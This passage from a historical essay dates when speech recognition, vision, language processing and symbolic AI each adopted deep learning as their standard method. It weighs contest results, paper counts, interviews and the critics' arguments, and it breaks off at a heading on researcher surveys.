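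R-CNN scored 53.3% on PASCAL VOC 2012, more than 30% higher in relative terms than the previous best result. The score, mean average precision, is higher when a system finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. As in speech recognition, the researchers had replaced one part of the system, here the hand-designed features, and kept familiar methods around it. Vision researchers could still use what they knew about proposing regions or training support vector machines.

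Malik had therefore helped settle a question that he and other sceptics had raised. He writes that the evidence was quite clear within a year or two, because students and company engineers were getting reproducible results in many settings. No one convincingly answered the theoretical worry, but researchers found that training worked anyway and left the explanation to theorists.

### What contest entries can and cannot show

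In 2012, only one team entered the ImageNet contest with a deep network. According to Kube-Dojo's *The ImageNet Smash*, an online history of the contest, the vast majority of entries used one in 2013, and almost all teams did in 2014. Deep learning therefore became the standard method among competitors in about a year. The best top-5 error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014.

Contest entrants probably adopted deep learning sooner than the rest of computer vision. Competitors want to win, so many will copy the previous year's winning method whatever they think of it. A team that still preferred hand-designed features in 2013 could expect to lose and might not enter, which would raise the share of deep networks even if no one had switched. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues), the organisers' own account, reports participants from more than fifty institutions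 over the years. That is a large contest but a small part of computer vision, and researchers who worked on other problems, such as reconstructing scenes in 3D, had little reason to take part.

Before 2012 the contest had the opposite bias and understated vision researchers' use of deep learning. Nobody entered a deep network until Krizhevsky did in 2012, but LeCun's group was training them for other vision tasks throughout 2010 and 2011.

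Entries are also weak evidence of what researchers believed. Someone could submit a deep network in 2014 and still agree with LeCun's reviewers that it taught us nothing about vision. Contest results can therefore show when deep learning was used and when it became standard, but not when anyone began to see it as the expected route. Recollections such as Malik's are better evidence of beliefs, but he was writing nearly five years later, when he knew the outcome.

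The contest entries also don't distinguish established researchers from newcomers. Individual histories suggest both mattered. Dahl was a student who brought the method from Toronto to Microsoft, but Deng had spent years on a rival approach to speech recognition, and Malik was an established researcher who had openly doubted neural networks. Deng and Malik each changed direction within a few years of the first good result in their field. They may not be typical, because the people who write the histories are those who converted and then succeeded.

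### When deep learning became standard

The best estimate for when speech recognition accepted deep learning is early 2013, with a plausible range from the middle of 2012 to the end of 2013. Microsoft and Google had deep networks in products by August 2012, and the four groups published their joint paper that November. LeCun (2013), in slides for a July lecture, dated the end of the older speech systems' dominance to 2011. That is probably too early for the field as a whole, because he was dating the change in the best systems and was an advocate of the new ones. Deng and colleagues still wrote in 2013 of a "revival of interest" in neural networks and organised a special conference session on them, which would be less likely if nearly everyone had switched long before.

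The best estimate for when computer vision accepted deep learning is spring 2014, with a range from autumn 2013 to the end of 2014. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that vision researchers switched "over the next year or two" after October 2012, which matches Malik's account and has its midpoint in April 2014. By then R-CNN had removed the main practical doubt, and most contest entries already used deep learning. LeCun's slides date the end of the older object-recognition systems to 2012, but he was again describing the best system rather than the typical one.

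Deep networks became standard in speech recognition about 0.3 years after AlexNet won in October 2012, and in image recognition about 1.5 years after. The speech figure could be slightly negative, since the range for speech begins before AlexNet's win. Speech researchers took a little over three years to make deep networks standard, counting from the first Toronto experiments, or about a year and a half, counting from the Switchboard result of August 2011. By these estimates, both fields changed their normal method roughly 18 months after a deep network won by a wide margin on a test that their members already trusted.

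## Counts of papers and interviews in language processing

Natural language processing adopted deep learning later and more gradually than speech recognition or computer vision. The field covers many separate tasks, such as translating text, parsing sentences and answering questions, and a method that did best on one could easily fail on another. No single contest marked the shift as ImageNet did in computer vision, so the evidence for when it happened comes mostly from papers and researchers' accounts.

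The field had already changed its main methods once before deep learning. Its main professional society, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), holds an annual conference of the same name. According to *Using the Full-text Content of Academic Articles to Identify and Evaluate Algorithm Entities* (2020), the methods named in ACL papers from before 1996 were mostly kinds of grammar. Statistical learning algorithms entered the top ten methods in the late 1990s and dominated only after 2005. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, describe this history as a series of fashions, with "AI as applied statistics" giving way in turn to deep networks. A senior researcher in 2010 had therefore seen statistical learning displace grammars fairly recently.

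### Word vectors, 2008 to 2014

In 2008 Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston proposed a single neural network for several language tasks. The survey *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (Young, Hazarika and colleagues, 2017) credits them with laying the foundation for many later systems. In follow-up work, Collobert and others showed that a simple network could beat most of the best existing systems at finding names, labelling parts of speech and working out who did what to whom in a sentence.

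Collobert and Weston were also the first to show that pre-trained word embeddings were useful. An embedding, or word vector, is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that represents a word. Older systems gave each word its own slot in a very long list, so "cat" was no closer to "dog" than to "Tuesday", and a system couldn't apply what it learned about one word to another. With embeddings, similar words have similar numbers, so a system can apply what it learned about "cat" to "dog".

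Few people in the field followed them at first. In *On Forgetting to Cite Older Papers*, Bollmann and Elliott (2020) extracted the references from 8,722 papers published in the main ACL conferences and journals between 2010 and 2019. They then checked when older papers that were popular in 2019 first appeared in those references. One was the 1997 paper on long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a memory of what came before. They found no citation to it before 2014. Their software made mistakes in reading references and may have missed a few citations, but it is unlikely that many computational linguists were training LSTMs in 2012 without citing the paper.

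Collobert and Weston had published at ICML rather than at a language conference, which may be part of the reason. Someone who read only the ACL proceedings could have missed their work for years.

Word vectors became popular after 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a fast program for producing them. One version of the program, skip-gram, takes a word from a text and tries to predict the words around it. Each word c has a vector v(c), and each candidate neighbour w has a second vector u(w). The predicted probability of finding w near c is

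p(w | c) = exp(u(w) · v(c)) / Σ exp(u(j) · v(c))

where the sum runs over every word j in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors to make the neighbours that really occur more probable. Words that appear in similar company end up with similar vectors, and nobody has to label any text. To many people's surprise, one could also do arithmetic with the results. In Young and colleagues' example, adding the vectors for "man" and "royal" gives something close to "king".

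Researchers took up word2vec almost immediately. In *NLP4NLP+5*, Mariani, Francopoulo and colleagues (2022) searched nearly 90,000 papers published between 1965 and 2020 in 34 conferences and journals on speech and language processing. Word2vec first appears in their collection in 2014, when well over a hundred authors mentioned it. In 2015 it was the third most frequently mentioned resource of any kind, after Wikipedia and WordNet, a database of word meanings.

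Convenience probably explains much of the contrast with 2008, when Collobert and Weston asked researchers to replace their whole system. A researcher could download word2vec, run it on text and feed the vectors to the laboratory's existing classifier, much as speech engineers had put a neural network into an otherwise unchanged recogniser.

However, word2vec is not strictly deep learning. It has a single hidden layer, and Young and colleagues describe the models that produce embeddings as shallow. Anyone counting deep learning papers from 2014 or 2015 has to decide whether to include the many papers that put word vectors into a support vector machine.

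### Manning's essay and the conferences of 2015 to 2017

*Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015) is an essay by Christopher Manning of Stanford, based on his address as president of the ACL. He wrote that deep learning had been reaching computational linguistics for several years, but that 2015 seemed to be when "the full force of the tsunami" hit the field's major conferences. He quoted the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who had compared language processing that summer to "a rabbit in the headlights" of deep learning.

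Manning was less impressed by the results than this suggests. He agreed with Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher who had said in September 2014 that he found the results in language less convincing than those in vision. Deep learning had not suddenly cut errors by 25% or 50% on the more demanding language tasks, and Manning thought this could easily remain true, since such gains might only be possible in signal processing tasks like speech and vision. Jordan also doubted that feeding huge amounts of data to black-box networks was the right approach to language, but Manning found this argument much less convincing.

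Manning also thought that most of the gains so far came from word vectors rather than depth. Adding vectors to an existing system was "not actually building Deep Learning models", he wrote, and he urged colleagues not to get stuck using them to improve their scores by a couple of percent. He had helped to create GloVe, the main alternative to word2vec, so he had no obvious motive to play down what word vectors had achieved or to deny that using them was deep learning.

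Manning made an exception for machine translation. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, and two colleagues at Google published a translation system made entirely of LSTMs. One network converts the source sentence into a list of numbers, and a second uses the list to produce the translation one word at a time. Statistical systems at the time relied on separately built components, including tables of matching phrases and a language model. Manning saw the new systems as early signs of what deep networks could do when a researcher specifies only the design and the measure of error and leaves the rest to training. Google began moving its public translation service to a neural network in autumn 2016.

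Manning told his colleagues not to panic. He argued that language processing is the study of language, not of a learning method, and that "the domain problems will not go away." Researchers would still have to work out how the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts, or how to describe the grammar of every language in one scheme. This claim about the field's purpose could hold even if deep learning became the normal method. MIRI's defenders argue similarly about superintelligence. But Manning didn't use his argument as a reason to ignore deep learning. He had been using neural networks in his own research and thought deep models would prove useful.

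The mood was more anxious two years later, at ACL 2017 in Vancouver. The new president, Joakim Nivre, said the field was booming. In the corridors, people asked whether any of the old field was left, whether neural networks were now the only technique they needed, and how they could compete without money for graphics chips. Many papers compared their systems only with systems from 2016 and 2017.

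Several of the invited speakers objected, though hardly anyone proposed returning to the methods of 2012. Mirella Lapata asked whether the success of word-by-word networks meant that researchers should discard all linguistic features, and concluded that sentence structure was coming back. She mainly wanted networks to use grammar, for instance by generating a tree of phrases instead of a string of words. Noah Smith warned against an "all-squash diet", a pun on the squashing functions inside neural networks.

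### What the paper counts show

In the best-known count, Young and colleagues charted the percentage of long papers at ACL, EMNLP, EACL and NAACL that used deep learning in each of the previous six years. They cited the chart as evidence that the field was "increasingly focusing" on the new methods. They don't explain in the caption or introduction how they decided which papers qualified, so it is risky to use the chart to date when deep learning first reached a majority. Suppose a quarter of a conference's papers trained a deep network and another third only added word vectors to an older classifier. A strict count would put deep learning at 25% and a generous one at 58%. The generous count could easily reach a majority a year or two before the strict one.

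Mariani and colleagues avoided such judgments by counting terms. "Hidden Markov model", the older speech method, appeared in more papers than "neural network" from the early 1990s until 2015, though use of "neural network" began rising steeply in 2013. Their collection contains more speech papers than language papers, so these dates are probably a little early for language alone. "Deep neural network" spread first among speech researchers and later reached the language conferences, while "embedding" spread from language to speech.

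Term counts can mislead too, because words change meaning. "Embedding" first appears in the collection in 1967 and "language model" in 1965, decades before either had anything to do with deep learning. A fashionable word can also spread faster than the practice it names. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) found that the share of papers mentioning language models rose from 35% at ACL 2020 to 84% at EMNLP 2023. Some of that rise is a real change in methods, and some must come from authors mentioning a popular topic.

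The opposite error may be larger, because authors stop naming a method once everybody uses it. In Mariani and colleagues' figures, only about 48% of papers from 2020 contain any form of "neural network", although networks were by then the normal method almost everywhere in the field. A historian who required the phrase to appear in most papers would wrongly conclude that the change had not yet happened. The number of ACL papers with "word embedding" in the title fell from ten in 2016 to four in 2017, when nearly every system used embeddings as its first step. The topic model in *DTECT* (2025) shows interest in the abbreviation for neural machine translation peaking in 2018, although the field did not return to phrase tables afterwards.

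Published papers also lag behind the research. Researchers usually submit to ACL several months before the conference and start the work some months before that, so a majority at a summer conference reflects choices they made the previous year. A count of ACL conferences also leaves out papers at ICML or ICLR, where some of the early neural work on language appeared.

### A date for language processing

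These sources are roughly consistent. Computational linguists barely used deep networks before 2014, when word2vec and the LSTM citations arrived. *ACL 2018 Highlights*, a conference report, recalls that word embeddings dominated the conferences of 2015 and 2016, so much that people joked about renaming EMNLP "Embedding Methods in Natural Language Processing". Much of that work was not deep learning by Manning's strict standard. The same report quotes him as calling 2017 the year of the two-way LSTM with attention, which is deep learning even by that standard.

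The best estimate for when deep learning became standard in language processing is spring 2016, with a range from early 2015 to early 2017. The early date fits if word vectors count as deep learning, and the late date is about when authors submitted papers for the Vancouver conference. Spring 2016 is about 3.5 years after AlexNet, two years after deep learning became standard in computer vision, and more than three years after it did in speech. Deep learning probably passed the lower threshold, "used", in 2014.

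Language researchers spent a large part of this lag waiting for something that worked. Speech and vision researchers each took roughly 18 months to make deep networks standard after a decisive win in their own field. The nearest equivalent in language was the first neural translation systems of autumn 2014, about 18 months before spring 2016. The match may be a coincidence, because those systems were promising but not yet decisive, and Manning could still write a year later that deep learning had brought no dramatic drop in errors. If anything, computational linguists changed methods on weaker evidence than vision researchers had demanded, though they had also seen speech and vision researchers switch first.

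The next big change came after deep learning was already standard. In October 2018 Google released BERT, a network trained to fill in missing words in a huge amount of text, which researchers could then adapt to their own tasks using fairly few labelled examples. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the ACL Anthology, the society's online archive, cited BERT. No more than two other papers have ever been cited by 20% of the archive's papers in a single year. These citations show how quickly the field could converge on one model once it had accepted deep learning, but they don't help date that acceptance.

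### What 26 researchers remembered

The citation figures for BERT come from *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023), which also reports interviews with 26 language researchers about how their field had changed. The team chose people from different career stages and research areas and asked them to recommend others to interview. Each interview lasted about an hour. The team sorted the transcripts by theme and checked the main claims against papers in the Anthology.

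Some interviewees said that neural networks were neglected before 2011 because of funding. Older researchers remembered that DARPA, the American military research agency, used to provide "patient money" without fixed deliverables. One said that the agency used to fund wild ideas that might turn into a breakthrough. By this account, after Anthony Tether became its director in 2001, the attitude was "show me the metrics" every year. Neural networks did badly on the yearly evaluations, so researchers had trouble getting money to improve them.

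Other interviewees strongly disagreed about the value of the metrics, saying that shared tests had brought people together and helped the field drop methods that were elegant but didn't perform. Both sides could be right about different years. A yearly test rewards whatever works best at the moment, which would have hurt neural networks while they were worse than the alternatives and helped them as soon as they were better. Speech researchers had the same kind of test and changed methods first. So metrics may explain why hardly anyone worked on neural networks for language in 2005, but they poorly explain why the field was slower than speech.

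Interviewees said that before the common deep learning toolkits existed, people wrote code from scratch for each project or used whatever their own group had built. One said they had spent "like 90% of our time" re-implementing papers. After the arrival of TensorFlow (2015), PyTorch and toolkits made especially for language, such as DyNet and AllenNLP, new students needed a few weeks to get started instead of six months. One interviewee said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Gururaja and colleagues call this a software lottery, in which an idea does well partly because the available tools suit it.

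This fits the history of word2vec, which was easy to use and spread at once, and of the LSTM, which was published in 1997 but was hard to use and took many years to spread. But software can't be the whole explanation. TensorFlow appeared in November 2015, when by Manning's account the wave of deep learning had already hit the field, and companies built language toolkits partly because so many people wanted to train networks on language. Software probably did more to speed up the last year or two of the change than to start it.

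The interviews are weaker evidence on dates than on reasons. They took place between November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and May 2023. People who have just watched a neural network become world-famous are likely to remember the earlier neglect of neural networks as an obvious mistake, even though the networks of 2005 performed badly. The 2011 date also comes from memory, and it is hard to reconcile with the citation record unless it refers to the first revival of interest rather than general use.

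The interview sample is biased in the same direction. All 26 interviewees had published at least three papers in the area, only one worked outside the United States, and people who had given up on the field were not included. Some interviewees mentioned colleagues from linguistics departments who had left because they felt alienated by the focus on machine learning. If many sceptics left, deep learning's share of the field would have risen even if none of them changed their minds.

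### Newcomers and converts

Gururaja and colleagues counted 715 people who published in the ACL's conferences and journals in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022, and found that the number of first-time authors has risen exponentially since the mid-2010s. These newcomers may have brought deep learning with them and outnumbered everyone else.

Most of the growth in the number of papers came after deep learning was already the normal method, so it can't explain the switch. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) lists 227 papers at EMNLP in 2014, 265 in 2016, 324 in 2017 and 549 in 2018. Bollmann and Elliott likewise found that the number of papers across the main ACL venues rose by 42% between 2017 and 2018. Even if all 38 of the extra papers at EMNLP in 2016 had used deep learning, about 42% of the other 227 would also have had to use it to make a majority.

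Newcomers can also replace much of a field without making it bigger, because others are always leaving. Mariani and colleagues found that about 32% of the authors in 2011 had never published in their collection before, and this rose to 43% by 2020. More than half of the authors they recorded published only one paper. At that rate of turnover, people who arrived after AlexNet might have made up half of the field's authors by 2016. If they did half of the work and used deep learning in 80% of it, everyone else would have needed to use it in only 20% of theirs for deep learning to reach 50% of the field's work.

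That is a guess, and the true figure for incumbents is probably higher. The average paper in 2015 had about 3.5 authors, typically including a student who ran the experiments and a supervisor who had been in the field for years, so a typical paper was the work of both an entrant and an incumbent. One of Gururaja and colleagues' mid-career interviewees said they now left "pushing numbers" to the graduate students. Such supervisors may have adopted deep learning by agreeing to their students' projects, which takes less conviction than learning a new method themselves but more than simply not interfering.

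Established researchers were quick to notice word vectors. The people who mentioned word2vec in 2014 include Manning, Claire Cardie, Jan Hajič and Philip Resnik, all of whom had been publishing since the 1990s. Manning had co-written a standard textbook on statistical language processing in 1999, so he had as much invested in the older methods as anyone. Some of these researchers may have mentioned word2vec without relying on it, and well-known researchers with many students are likely to appear early on any such list. Even so, a fair number of established researchers were at least trying out neural methods within about two years of AlexNet.

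The language-processing researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues were still arguing in 2023 about how far deep learning would go, including whether making models larger was real progress or just the easiest thing to publish.

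## Published arguments of symbolic AI researchers who held out

Among mainstream AI researchers, those in knowledge representation, planning and automated reasoning were closest in outlook to the early safety theorists. Both groups started from what an intelligent system would have to know and infer, and both preferred designs that people could inspect. Symbolic AI researchers also ran competitions, but no deep network caused an upset in them comparable to AlexNet's. Their publications about deep learning are therefore the best record of how they responded to it.

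Hardly any of the well-known symbolic AI researchers who criticized deep learning from 2013 to 2018 rejected it outright. Some chose to use it only for perception and leave the reasoning to symbols, while others combined networks and symbolic methods in a single system.

### High scores and cheap tricks

Hector Levesque worked on knowledge representation at the University of Toronto, where Hinton's group built AlexNet. In August 2013 he gave a lecture at IJCAI, a major AI conference, about what good test results prove. In the published version, *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014), he asked what we learn when "cheap tricks" are enough to produce a good semblance of intelligent behaviour. A program might answer general-knowledge questions by choosing whichever answer appears most often on web pages near the words of the question, and could score well without knowing anything about the subject. Levesque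 concluded that the science of AI should study intelligent behaviour itself and what it depends on, not just produce a good imitation.

Levesque accused the field of "serial silver bulletism", a habit of always looking to the next big thing, rather than attacking neural networks in particular. The examples were expert systems, which had been symbolic AI's own great hope in the 1980s, and Big Data. The accusation appears in Gary Marcus's account of the lecture, written that month and reprinted in part in The Dish's *How To Boost Artificial Intelligence’s IQ?* (2013).

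Levesque had already proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test designed to rule out such tricks. In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. The two versions share almost all their words, so counting words should help very little, and a reader has to know something about councils and protests to tell who "they" are.

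In *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2015), Ernest Davis, who studies commonsense reasoning at New York University, wrote that in the best case, the challenge would lead AI researchers to see past the "false promise" of learning from large collections of text and return to the foundations of common sense. That same year, Manning watched deep learning flood the language conferences. When IJCAI held the contest in July 2016, the best of four entrants got 58% of the first-round questions right, according to the encyclopedia article *Winograd Schema Challenge*.

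By about 2020, language models trained on huge amounts of text answered roughly 90% of the original Winograd schemas correctly. Someone who shares Levesque's view can reply that the models had found subtler tricks, and may be right. But a critic can say the same about any test, and one who always does is no longer predicting anything about what networks can do.

Adnan Darwiche, who studies automated reasoning at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that the meaning of success had changed. His 2017 paper *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* uses machine translation as an example. Early researchers measured how far a system fell short of 100%, for example by having it translate a sentence from English into Russian and back. People who read foreign web pages care how far a system is above 0%, because even a rough translation is useful to them. Darwiche thought that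 progress by the second measure was weak evidence of progress by the first. His warning was fair in 2017, but it would no longer apply if the systems improved enough to meet the old standard.

### Functions, models and solvers

Darwiche argued mainly that deep learning fits functions to data, whereas human-level intelligence also needs models. His example was a balloon under a lever. Blowing air into the balloon raises the lever, and a function fitted to many recorded pairs of air volume and lever position can predict the position well. But unlike a model of the mechanism, the function contains nothing about how the device works, so it can't explain why the lever moves as it does or predict what happens if somebody pinches the balloon.

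He did not claim that functions could never be enough. He wrote that any behaviour is a function from what a system senses to what it does, so what matters is whether the function is small enough to store and whether researchers can estimate it from the data they have. Speech and image recognition had turned out to need simpler functions than expected, but he did not know how many other abilities would. *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* later adopted his terms and pointed out that they do not simply separate learning from reasoning, since some programs learn the weights of an explicit model from data.

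Marcus, a psychologist rather than a symbolic AI researcher, made the longest public case for symbols. In November 2012, a month after the AlexNet result, he wrote in the New Yorker that deep learning was only part of the challenge of building intelligent machines. *Deep Learning* (January 2018) took the same position and listed ten limits. Marcus wrote that deep learning needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, had no natural way to represent hierarchical structure (such as a clause inside a clause), and struggled with inferences that a text does not spell out. He also wrote that it was opaque, made little use of prior knowledge, could not inherently tell causes from correlations, assumed a stable world, gave answers that users could not fully trust, and was hard to build robust systems with.

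Marcus traced many of these limits to one weakness he had found in a 1997 experiment. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, but showed them only even numbers. The networks then copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones, giving 14 for 15, for instance. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never seen a case in which the last digit should be 1. Marcus concluded that networks interpolate between their training examples but do not extrapolate beyond them, and that adding layers did not help.

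He also had newer evidence. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen neural systems fell from 75% to 36%. Another team found that a network trained to play the Atari game Breakout failed when they moved the paddle to a slightly different height.

Hector Geffner, a planning researcher in Barcelona, compared two kinds of program in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018). A learner uses data or experience to find a function f, and can then compute f(x) quickly for each new input x. A solver computes f(x) without training, from a description of the problem x, such as the actions available and the goal. Geffner likened learners to System 1, the fast and intuitive side of the mind in some psychological theories, and solvers to System 2, the slow and deliberate side.

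Geffner reported that a planner called IW(1) played Atari games about as well as DeepMind's network. The network needed long training and then reacted almost instantly, while IW(1) needed no training but had to search before each move, for half a second in one version. It searches through possible sequences of moves and drops any situation that does not make some feature of the game true for the first time. The number of situations it explores therefore grows only in proportion to the number of features, where an ordinary search would grow exponentially.

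His strongest objection was that a neural network takes inputs of a fixed size. This does not matter in Go, where the board is always the same size, but a planner must handle any number of blocks or trucks. He knew of attention mechanisms, which let a network select from a long input, but doubted that they would help much with planning. Modern language models rely on attention and can read inputs as long as several books. They still have a maximum input length, so he was right in principle, but the limit has mattered far less than he expected.

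### Refusal, perception only, or combination

None of these four critics told researchers to stop using neural networks. Levesque came close to rejecting them, since he thought good performance alone did not count as progress in the science of AI, but he objected more to a standard of evidence than to a method. Davis's hopes in 2015 came closer to rejection, although they concerned everything that learned from large bodies of text, not just neural networks.

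Marcus mostly wanted to use deep learning for perception. He called it "one tool among many" and wanted to combine it with symbolic systems, which he thought excelled at inference and abstraction. In his 2018 Nautilus essay, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, he wrote that networks would handle many aspects of perceptual classification while symbols played a vital role in abstract reasoning. He also welcomed early attempts to combine the two more closely by putting symbol-like operations inside networks.

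Darwiche and Geffner both wanted to combine deep learning with symbolic methods, and both pointed to DeepMind's game programs. Darwiche stressed that AlphaGo used decades-old search techniques as well as a neural network. Geffner described how, in its successor AlphaZero, a network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses this output to look ahead. The network then learns from the search results, so each improves the other. In a system that uses deep learning only for perception, by contrast, the network labels its input and has no part in the reasoning that follows.

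All four had therefore accepted that deep learning was useful, but none expected it to lead to human-level AI on its own. Muehlhauser had also wanted a different design in 2013, but for safety reasons. Darwiche was much less worried about danger, and wrote that recent progress came nowhere near justifying worry about doomsday scenarios. He did, however, record a remark by his colleague Mike Wellman that the surprising success of deep learning showed how suddenly advances could come.

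### Replies from deep learning researchers

Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine learning researcher, answered Marcus within days. Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reports that he called the article disappointing and objected that networks learn representations as well as mappings. A translation network, for example, reads a sentence, stores a representation of it and generates a new sentence from that representation. Dietterich said this worked better than anything symbolic AI had ever produced. LeCun agreed, and said Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations.

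Dietterich was right about translation, but his reply did not address the evidence that networks failed on unfamiliar inputs. LeCun raised a more important point, suggesting that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which people label the training examples. Marcus had in fact discussed learning without labels. He thought it useful, but wrote that systems would still need large amounts of data and that he saw no progress in it towards open-ended inference. This was probably his worst forecast, because language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of unlabelled text.

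Yoshua Bengio conceded more, saying in an interview in late 2018 that he wanted to build on deep learning and extend it to reasoning and learning about causes. Marcus agreed with "virtually every word". They still disagreed about the remedy, and Bengio's talk at NeurIPS in 2019 on what he called System 2 deep learning made this clear. He used the same distinction as Geffner, but he wanted a new generation of neural networks to do the deliberate reasoning that Geffner assigned to solvers.

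Hinton's public statements varied. In 2017 he told Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, and Marcus quoted this as support. But Marcus recalls in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, published in Noema, that Hinton also compared work on symbols to wasting time on petrol engines when electric ones were obviously better. In November 2020 Hinton told Technology Review that deep learning was "going to be able to do everything". Much of this record comes from Marcus, who was a party to the dispute, but it suggests that in 2017 and 2018 even the leaders of deep learning thought existing methods fell well short of human-level AI, and that most of them expected better networks to close the gap.

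### The arguments in late 2026

Mathematics is a hard test for these arguments because Geffner named writing a proof as a typical System 2 activity. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The same month, an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of a new algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT, which Anthropic published as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. SAT, the best-known problem for solvers, was the first example on Geffner's list of such problems, and he had described complete algorithms for all of them as taking exponential time or worse. The new algorithm came from a learner and is faster, at least in theory.

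Neural systems have clearly overcome the limit on open-ended inference, and they probably could not write such proofs without handling hierarchical structure. They have also passed some of Marcus's smaller tests. He invented the word "schmister" for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, and wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a definition like this. Chatbots now do this routinely. But they still need far more training text than any person could read, so his complaint about data is still partly right.

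Results in mathematics can't settle the rest of Marcus's list. He gave Go as an example of the kind of stable world where deep learning should do well. Mathematics has fixed rules too, so a system's proof is little evidence of how well it would do in economics or politics. Nor does a proof show whether the system can tell causes from correlations. And networks remain opaque, even to the people who train them.

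Lean, the proof-checking language that OpenAI used, is a symbolic system. Proofs in Lean are written as explicit statements, and a program checks that each step follows by fixed rules. Researchers who run this check concede Marcus's point that they shouldn't simply trust a network's answer, and they rely on a symbolic system for a guarantee that the network can't give.

OpenAI's use of Lean does not show that networks need symbolic systems to reason. Its models found the local smoothing proof on October 18, and the Lean version followed a day later. Marcus proposed that networks would perceive and symbolic systems would infer, but here a network did the inferring and a symbolic program checked the result. Human mathematicians also use Lean to check their proofs, and nobody concludes that they can't reason without it.

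Advocates of combining neural networks with symbolic programs have a better case when developers use a proof checker during training and reward the network for proofs that pass. This resembles AlphaZero, in which a learner improves with the help of a symbolic program. Marcus also accepted that a network might itself implement symbol manipulation. If the models do this internally, he was right that reasoning requires it but wrong that engineers would have to build it in.

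The systems that critics described in 2018 did fail in the ways they listed, so the critics were not unreasonable, but they were wrong to expect those failures to last.

### Two editions of a textbook

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, is the standard AI textbook and covers symbolic AI at length. Its third edition, dated 2010, covers neural networks in a section of about ten pages, within a chapter on learning from examples, and has no chapter on deep learning. A later section covers support vector machines.

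The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook (2020) has one chapter on deep learning and another on deep learning for language. In the global edition, these take up about 56 pages, excluding end-of-chapter summaries and notes. Pearson's page for the book, *Artificial Intelligence*, also lists revisions to the coverage of vision, language and speech, so the true increase is larger. Deep learning researcher Ian Goodfellow helped with the first chapter, and Jacob Devlin and Ming-Wei Chang, two of BERT's creators, helped with the second.

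Meanwhile, the part on knowledge, reasoning and planning shrank from 246 pages to 177, but much of that drop came from moving the exercises online. Without the end-of-chapter material, it shrank by a fifth, from about 189 pages to 151. Symbolic methods still had nearly three times as much space as the two deep learning chapters.

The editions are ten years apart, so they date the change only to within a decade. Textbooks also keep older material because teachers have built courses on it. Still, the 2020 edition plainly treats deep learning as something a student of AI needs in addition to logic and planning.

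### How late symbolic AI was

The published critics are not representative of symbolic AI researchers, because people with strong views are more likely to write essays than those who quietly change or keep their methods. The critics also knew and promoted one another's work. Marcus publicised Levesque's lecture and thanked Davis for comments on his appraisal, Darwiche credited Geffner with one of his observations, and Geffner cited Darwiche and Marcus. The four essays are therefore weaker evidence than essays by four people who had reached the same view separately.

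Some doubters also kept quiet. Darwiche wrote his first draft in November 2016 and held it back for months after a colleague warned him about its negative tone. He released it in July 2017, and it became the cover article of Communications of the ACM in October 2018. A young vision researcher told him that a top conference would no longer accept a vision paper without a deep learning component, which was "kind of depressing". Another young researcher had felt the same pressure years earlier from advocates of support vector machines.

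The essays show that some well-informed specialists still rejected deep learning as a complete route to human-level AI more than five years after AlexNet. Estimating how many of their colleagues agreed requires other evidence, preferably surveys.

In June 2018 Geffner wrote that most work on planners and solvers still aimed to extend those methods, not to integrate them with learning. If he was right about his field, deep learning was not yet standard there, and the lag from October 2012 was at least 5.7 years, well over the 3.5 years estimated for language processing. We can't infer from his remark when the lag ended, and the field may never reach 50% adoption, because someone who proves that a circuit is correct may have little use for a neural network.

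Symbolic AI researchers had changed their methods before. Darwiche recalled that in the late 1980s many of them rejected probability, arguing that people don't reason probabilistically. They dropped this objection once probabilistic methods began to solve commonsense problems that logic had failed to solve for over a decade. In 2018 planners and logicians had seen few comparable results from deep learning on their own problems, so much of their lag, like that of the language researchers, came from waiting for a method that worked.

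## Surveys of whether deep learning would lead to human-level AI

A safety researcher deciding what to work on has to guess what kind of system the first human-level AI will be. Contest results help little with this guess. The most direct evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers, but few included this question.

Most surveys asked when human-level AI would arrive rather than which methods would produce it. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015. About a fifth of those contacted replied (352 people), and their combined answers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 45 years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed some of the same people in late 2019. Both surveys defined human-level AI by the tasks a machine could do. In 2016 Open Philanthropy explained this focus on capabilities by saying that they matter more than designs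 for judging risks and benefits, and are probably easier to forecast because companies have a stronger incentive to reach a capability than to reach it in a particular way. The focus makes sense for forecasting, but it means that surveys from the years when deep learning was becoming standard provide little evidence about which methods people expected to lead to human-level AI.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013

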